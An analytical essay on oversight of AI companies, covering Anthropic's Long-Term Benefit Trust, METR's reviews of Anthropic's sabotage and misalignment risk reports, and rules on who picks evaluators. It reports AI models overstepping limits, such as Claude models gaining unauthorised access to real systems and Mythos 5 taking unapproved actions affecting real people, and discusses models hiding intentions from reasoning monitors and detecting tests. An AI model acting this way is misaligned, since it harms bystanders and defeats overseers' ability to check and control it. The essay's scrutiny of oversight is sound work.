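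Besides Christiano, the first trustees Anthropic's board chose were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND research institute, and the heads of three charities: Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson. Only Shah, who chairs the Trust, was still a trustee in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the other trustees at that time as Stubbs; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July. One seat was vacant.

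So most of the present trustees were chosen by other trustees, as Anthropic had promised, but the company still takes part in the selection. When it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, Anthropic wrote that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The original announcement had mentioned only a vote of the trustees.

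"Consultation" could mean that the trustees tell the company their choice as a courtesy, or that the company can informally veto it. India's constitution uses the same word for the appointment of judges, and the Supreme Court gave it opposite meanings in 1981 and 1993. Anthropic could clear this up by saying whether the trustees have ever appointed someone the company opposed, or dropped someone after it objected.

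Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve Anthropic's mission or could raise questions about the trustees' independence. Both may be true, because founders who worry about dangerous AI have reason to pick trustees who share that worry, but also ones who trust the founders' judgement about what to do.

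The one-year terms create a smaller problem. The other trustees decide whether to renew a trustee's term, so a trustee is under more pressure to agree with them than to please Anthropic.

### A trustee becomes an executive

Kahn reports that Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. At the Trust he had helped choose the directors who supervise Anthropic's managers, and his new job made him one of those managers.

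When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The ban on shareholding covers what trustees own while they serve, but not what they may hope to earn afterwards. Aney and colleagues found this weakness among Indian judges who could expect government posts on retirement.

There is no evidence that Cuéllar went easy on the company, and he may not have thought about a job there until Anthropic offered one. But every trustee now knows that a trustee can go on to a senior job at the company. Anyone on the board who wants such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it.

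Whatever rules the Trust had in August did not prevent Cuéllar's move. A waiting period of a year or two before the company could hire former trustees would remove much of the temptation, with few drawbacks. A permanent ban would be excessive, since it might put off good candidates.

### Four seats out of seven

The Trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but for part of 2026 only three of those seats were filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists who had elected each director as of 7 October. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei,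 the president. Investors had elected Yasmin Razavi.

That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have made the decision if the board had split along those lines over a risky release. Such a split may have been unlikely, because directors have no duty to side with whoever elected them. The Trust's main source of power is its majority on the board. The trustees could have restored that majority at any time by filling the seat, but they went at least four months without it.

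Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 changed who elects the other three directors. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out a plan to give the company's seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director whom the Trust does not elect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust and the founders can therefore fill the whole board between them, and that issuing more ordinary shares would not dilute the founders' majority.

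One of Anthropic's reasons for the founders' share is that it protects the company from investors who want faster profits. It also protects the founders from everyone except the Trust.

The Trust's power over the board was meant to make the board more independent, but it also exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq stock exchange rule with the same purpose. Because the Trust elects a majority of directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

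The president's place on the committee matters more if the committee suggests candidates for the Trust's four seats. She would then help propose the people who will supervise her and her brother, much as chief executives do in Hermalin and Weisbach's model. The trustees could still refuse, but because they work part-time, they may come to rely on the committee's shortlist. If the committee deals only with the other three seats, her place on it changes little, because the founders already control those seats.

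Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust elected both, and neither works for the company. Judging by how its members were appointed, this committee looks more independent than OpenAI's. But neither man has made a career in AI safety, so they probably rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain the risks.

### What the trustees can stop

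If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not order anyone to stop. According to Popular AI, the prospectus rules out any authority for the trustees over day-to-day management or strategy. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. All four of those directors would then have to vote together to outvote the other three before the board could instruct the chief executive.

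This could take weeks, while a release can go ahead in a day. The trustees would also need to hear about the model early enough. Anthropic has to give them advance notice of certain major actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that the Swiss magazine Bilanz published in German, goes further and reports that the Trust can block important decisions. On loops' reading of the charter, the trustees would have to do this through the directors they elect.

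Anthropic expected the Trust's members to concentrate on extreme events and long-range matters, not to approve individual releases. They might consider, for example, whether managers have good reasons to test models carefully for catastrophic risks before rushing to release them. That is a sensible job for a part-time body, but it doesn't settle who can block the release of a particular model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on such a decision.

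### Who can overrule the trustees

Changes to the Trust normally need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other shareholders. A large enough majority of shareholders can also make changes without the trustees, and the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" because it considered the Trust an experiment that was unlikely to be right at the first attempt.

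Critics replied that the failsafe could make the arrangement meaningless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had not shown the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked, because it had not published the terms. The post also quotes the Trust's lawyers, who say the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They do not list the public, for whose benefit the Trust exists. At OpenAI, by contrast, a state attorney general signed the terms.

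Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for three years, and it was still private days before the prospectus appeared. It is now public as one of the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed on 26 October (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). This answers the complaint about secrecy, although Anthropic released the agreement only as part of its stock market listing.

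It does not answer the complaint about power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. Rijo notes that employees lose these shares if they go to work for a rival. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

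The need for employees' support is a safeguard if employees care more about safety than their managers do. Some probably joined Anthropic for that reason. But OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023, when they had no formal vote. The jobs of Anthropic's employees, and in many cases the value of their shares, also depend on the company's success. If the trustees wanted to hold back a profitable model, the managers who built it and the staff who stood to gain from it would have the power to overrule them.

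There still has to be some way to remove trustees. Five people who choose their own successors and whom nobody can remove would have the collegium's main defect and less experience. The weakness at Anthropic is that the founders and employees hold the override, and they have more to gain from a compliant Trust than a court or a public official would.

The founders' control may not last. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for shareholders to replace the board quickly. Anthropic has also planned for the Trust's special share passing to someone else or disappearing, citing "long-term flexibility".

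### Different strengths, different gaps

The two arrangements are strong in nearly opposite places, as the table shows.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Members come from the Foundation's board, which overlaps with the company's | Anthropic's board chose the first trustees; trustees now choose, in consultation with Anthropic |
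| Tenure and removal | The chair must stay off the company's board | One-year terms; founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |
| Money | The Foundation owns 26% of the company | Trustees hold no shares, but one became an executive |
| Information | Largely from OpenAI's staff | Advance notice of certain major actions |
| Power to act | Can halt a release | Can elect and remove four of seven directors |

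OpenAI's committee can act quickly on a particular model, but its members belong to a board with close ties to the business. Anthropic's trustees are further from the business and have more power to change who runs it, but they cannot directly stop a release. A veto like the committee's would let them do so, but it would also make the choice of trustees matter far more to Anthropic, and so increase the temptation to influence that choice.

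Information is a weakness at both companies, and it is the one outsiders know least about. Anthropic now reports on its progress every year, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with about two pages of commentary from the Trust. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. The commentary gives trustees a regular place to criticise Anthropic, but in a document that Anthropic publishes. Readers would learn more from a separate report listing what the trustees asked for and what the company refused.

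### One expert in four places

Christiano's career shows how few people companies and governments turn to for this work. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where the external evaluator METR began as a project. In 2023 he became one of Anthropic's first trustees. He left the following year for the US government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, while remaining a senior technical adviser at the government centre.

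None of this suggests that he is lenient, and he has criticised OpenAI's safety record in public. Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, praised his technical judgement, and the Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. But when the same person serves as employee, trustee, official and committee member, a second opinion may come from someone who trained with, hired or worked beside the person who gave the first. The two are then more likely to make the same mistakes.

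Anthropic's present trustees, a charity executive, a security expert, an economist and an astrophysicist, are unlikely to owe their careers to the AI industry, and Stubbs has spent decades judging scientific evidence. But none of them is primarily an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz complains that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. He has a point, because trustees who cannot assess a safety argument have to choose whose assessment to believe. One or two AI safety specialists among the five, with a budget to hire advisers whom Anthropic does not pick, would help without filling the Trust with people from the same small circle.

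OpenAI's Foundation has dealt with the overlap in Christiano's jobs by limiting the government one. As an adviser to the centre, he will take no part in anything related to OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company. The limits on his government work prevent him from helping the government to judge a model that he may have to judge for OpenAI. But while he holds both posts, the government's testing centre cannot use one of the country's most experienced AI safety researchers to test models.

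## External evaluators that work with the companies' consent

External evaluators depend on the company for access and usually cannot stop a release, but what they publish gives some evidence of how freely they work. The fullest record comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which published at least five reviews of Anthropic's assessments of its own risks between October 2025 and November 2026.

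### A correction before publication

In 2025 Anthropic tried out a new kind of document, a written argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from the models then in use was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

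METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reached the same conclusion. METR had seen the internal review and the full text of the report, including passages that Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to look for discrepancies. It had completed one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistency.

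The most useful exchange was about the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Overseers read this text for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure from training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Without METR's question, the error might well have been published.

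Anthropic withheld only short passages, and METR judged that it had good reasons. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check METR's review before publication, but Anthropic changed nothing. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of them. A review should lead to such fixes, but they also kept readers from seeing how weak Anthropic's first attempt at the report was.

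### Two versions of each review

METR dealt with this problem the next time. On 11 February 2026 it received Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It asked the company more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review two weeks later. After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones. METR then published both versions of its review and recommended that people read the first, which covered Anthropic's original report.

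The later version, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, still contains sharp criticism. METR agreed that the risk was very low but was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model could not hide bad goals from the company's tests. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and METR thought Anthropic had not examined how far this affected the results.

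METR also objected to how Anthropic had used a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first said that this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could have pressured them. A company that goes back only to the people who gave the worrying answer is doing something close to reviewer shopping.

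Anthropic could have vetoed this review altogether, and METR said it wanted to end such vetoes in future. METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic withheld five passages of its own report. METR thought disclosing them would have done the company some harm without telling the public much, though it wanted Anthropic to release some information from one of them.

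METR's next review, in May 2026, was harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI taking over research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk and had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests of the model, had since shown that the model could not do the research in question.

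METR again published an original review and an updated one. The updated one, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, takes account of the changes Anthropic planned to make and draws on non-public material from the company. METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

None of these three reviews could have stopped a release, because Anthropic's customers were already using the models. METR counted this in the company's favour, writing in March that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to decide before a launch does not have such evidence.

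### The incident that Anthropic had missed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for an independent review by METR. Anthropic and METR agreed on an inquiry in September.

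Before the inquiry formally began, it led Anthropic to discover a fourth incident, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had found the other three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed, and it contained the fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

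An outside partner built the tests in which all four incidents occurred, so external evaluators can make dangerous mistakes too. Independence from Anthropic would not have prevented this mistake.

### More access and more redactions

METR's fourth review was fairly light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had issued in August. Anthropic could veto the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not alter their conclusions.

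Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also reported that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Telling the public which way unpublished evidence points is among the most valuable things a reviewer with access can do.

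By then Anthropic had begun to offer METR more access. On 15 October, it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team has six members and can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave them computers and desks, and it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

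The first large result of closer access came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the question for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

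METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is believable because a rival would learn a lot from an account of what speeds up Anthropic's research. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where another expert might have judged differently.

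During the assessment, METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This does not necessarily contradict the October announcement, because Anthropic made it after most of the eleven weeks had passed and because Anthropic's own risk assessors may not see everything either.

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR gained access to much more information, and Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis. But Anthropic also went from withholding a few short passages from the public to withholding most of the key evidence. The increases in access and withholding are probably connected, because an evaluator that sees more secrets has more it cannot publish. An agreement that protects the evaluator's conclusions is worth having, but it does not let outsiders check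 them.

METR's access exposed one gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had produced a large speed-up but had not yet doubled the old pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just under double, and it considered more than double plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was not false, but "about double" would have been more informative.

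METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published separately the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Of METR's objections, this comes closest to disputing a decision Anthropic made, rather than only the argument for it.

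### Terms that four companies accepted

METR has also tried to loosen the companies' control by reviewing several of them at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. Each could decide what non-public information of its own METR could disclose, but none could approve or reject the report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication for notice only, though it made small edits in response to their comments.

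Any company could leave the project for any reason until it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. A reader of the finished report therefore cannot tell whether the four companies were the only ones that started, or whether a fifth pulled out after seeing a bad assessment.

METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected both its offer of an exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR listed these omissions among the ways its need for good relations had shaped the report, though careful reviewers leave out claims they can't defend, whoever they work with. Nobody outside can check how defensible these claims were.

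### What published criticism can rule out

METR said publicly that Anthropic's report failed to support its conclusion. It also published the harsher first draft of a review and recommended it over the milder second one. Anthropic went on to give METR more access. This is good evidence against the crudest suspicion, that METR writes what the company wants.

METR's agreement is much weaker evidence of either honesty or capture. In all five reviews, it accepted that the risk was low. Suppose an honest reviewer had a 95% chance of agreeing each time, because the models really were fairly safe, and a captured reviewer would always agree. Five agreements in a row would then raise the odds of capture by a factor of only about 1.3. The hard test would be a model that METR considered too dangerous to release, and these reviews include no such case.

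The kind of criticism METR has published is also fairly easy for Anthropic to tolerate. A company can accept being told that its argument has gaps if the same review says that the risk is low, and it can even cite the review as proof of openness. A review that threatened a launch worth billions of dollars would be much harder to tolerate, and nobody knows how Anthropic would respond to one.

A record of published reviews also omits reviews that were never done. Anthropic decides which of its reports go to an outsider, and nobody publishes a list of the reviews that a company considered but did not commission. Anthropic also decides whom to invite. Besides METR, it works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The published reviews would not show whether a stricter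 group had been left out.

Fear of losing access could affect even an honest evaluator. METR's account of its May report shows that the need for good relations shaped some of its choices, though METR stands by the report's conclusions. Dario Amodei proposed in September that every leading AI company embed outside evaluators, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic Gyges (2026) replies that a bank cannot throw out its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

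The reply about legal power is correct, and Amodei's comparison makes the arrangement sound better than it is. But Gyges goes too far in treating METR's presence as an attempt to avoid oversight. Although METR can't do a bank supervisor's job, it has told the public several things about Anthropic that the public could not have found out alone.

### Money and personal ties

According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment but accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. It used them mostly to analyse data. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from leading AI companies. Gyges objects that tokens are worth money and that METR is therefore not financially independent. The tokens probably matter less than Gyges suggests, since METR needs them only to do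 the work. METR could not replace the access Anthropic gives it, because no other funder can provide that.

Some evaluators have closer ties to the company than others. Accenture and Anthropic announced a business partnership in December 2025 under which about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to meet the second condition easily. But a firm that earns fees by helping clients adopt Claude has some reason not to publish anything alarming about it, and a test of dependence will not detect that incentive.

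Personal ties are harder to regulate because the field is small. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who soon afterwards joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them.

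None of these ties shows that a finding was wrong, and AI companies and safety officials told Curi that people from the leading labs are well suited to the work. Auditors usually deal with such ties by keeping the people who have them off the job. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its staff for conflicts of interest and publish the result. The review would be cheap, and METR would benefit most from it if the critics are wrong.

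### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

A funder can also get an evaluator to keep the funding secret. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known this.

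Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, wrote on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the arrangement until about the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch later said that OpenAI owned 300 of the problems and that Epoch was withholding the solutions to 50 to test whether a model had memorised the rest.

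There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. When Epoch tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported, but the gap has innocent explanations. In its own test, OpenAI had used more computing power and an earlier version of the model, and the two sets of problems differed. To its credit, Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI had been its customer.

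The damage came from keeping OpenAI's funding secret. Mathematicians could not decide whether they wanted to write problems for OpenAI, and readers of the December announcement did not know that the company reporting the score had commissioned the test. One sentence disclosing the funding in the original paper would have prevented both. A contract that forbids an evaluator from naming its funder should disqualify the evaluation, whatever the score.

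### Rules on who chooses

Most rules on external evaluation let the company choose its evaluator, as the table shows. They differ mainly in what they require the company to do or disclose.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy on external review | In use | Anthropic |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed by companies in 2026 | The company |
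| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | The company |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The company, if it uses one |
| California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025 | Did not pass in 2025 | The company, from a list approved by the state |

Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, provides for outside experts to review the company's risk reports in some circumstances. The experts must be free of major conflicts of interest, which is a sensible standard, but Anthropic both appoints them and judges whether they meet it. Companies that signed the White House accord promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that promise also lets the companies choose them.

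The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more detailed. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks. The evaluators need relevant expertise, technical skill and good security. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. The second exception is reasonable in a field with so few experts, but a company that offered poor terms might also get no suitable applicants.

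Article 92 of the AI Act is the only rule in the table that takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. It lets the European Commission evaluate a model, demand access to it and appoint independent experts. The Commission can do this only when the information a company has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU, so these evaluations are not routine. Even if the Commission never uses the power, it gives companies a reason to choose credible evaluators themselves.

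California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use outside assessors and, when they release a new model, report how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, with each company hiring its own auditor, but legislators removed that requirement.

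SB 813, a separate Californian bill, would have created a market in approved reviewers. Under the 2025 version, the state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would gain some protection against lawsuits. State approval would keep out the worst reviewers, but developers would still choose among the approved ones and would pick the most lenient if they could identify it. The earlier reviewer-shopping calculation shows how much harm one such reviewer can do. The bill would largely avoid this problem if the state assigned the certifier, as Gujarat's regulator now assigns pollution auditors.

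The newest international text is vaguer. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines, and the promise leaves the choice of tester with the developer.

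The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, wants regular audits of AI companies and has proposed four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level would rely heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest could rule out deliberate deception with enough confidence to support a treaty between rival states. The levels would make it easier to see how much an audit had established. But they have no legal force, and they would not by themselves stop companies from hiring their own auditors.

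Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese labs review one another's models, according to Curi. A rival would not want to be lenient, but it would be eager to find fault and learn trade secrets, so companies would probably show it very little.

Another problem would remain no matter who chose the evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people talk about auditing as if the science were more advanced than it is, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can check accounts against accounting standards, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what counts as evidence while collecting it. This strengthens the case for publishing the evidence, since other researchers cannot develop shared standards from conclusions alone. It also makes the choice of evaluator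 more important, because results depend more on who does the evaluation when the methods are unsettled.

### Government institutes

Unlike METR's staff, those of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are appointed and paid by the British government. In August 2026 AISI published findings unwelcome to Anthropic, from a test of the company's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unapproved actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The report also embarrassed AISI, which had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. It has since changed that practice.

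But no British law requires a company to hand over a model before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading AI companies had still not given the institute early access, although they had agreed to testing months earlier at a summit hosted by the British prime minister. Access has improved greatly since then, but companies still decide whether to give it. For the 2026 test, Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models under voluntary agreements.

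An institute may also answer to ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country. When a government appoints the tester, the company can't pick a lenient one, but an institute that has to ask for each new model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A legal right to obtain the model would remove that reason for both METR and AISI.
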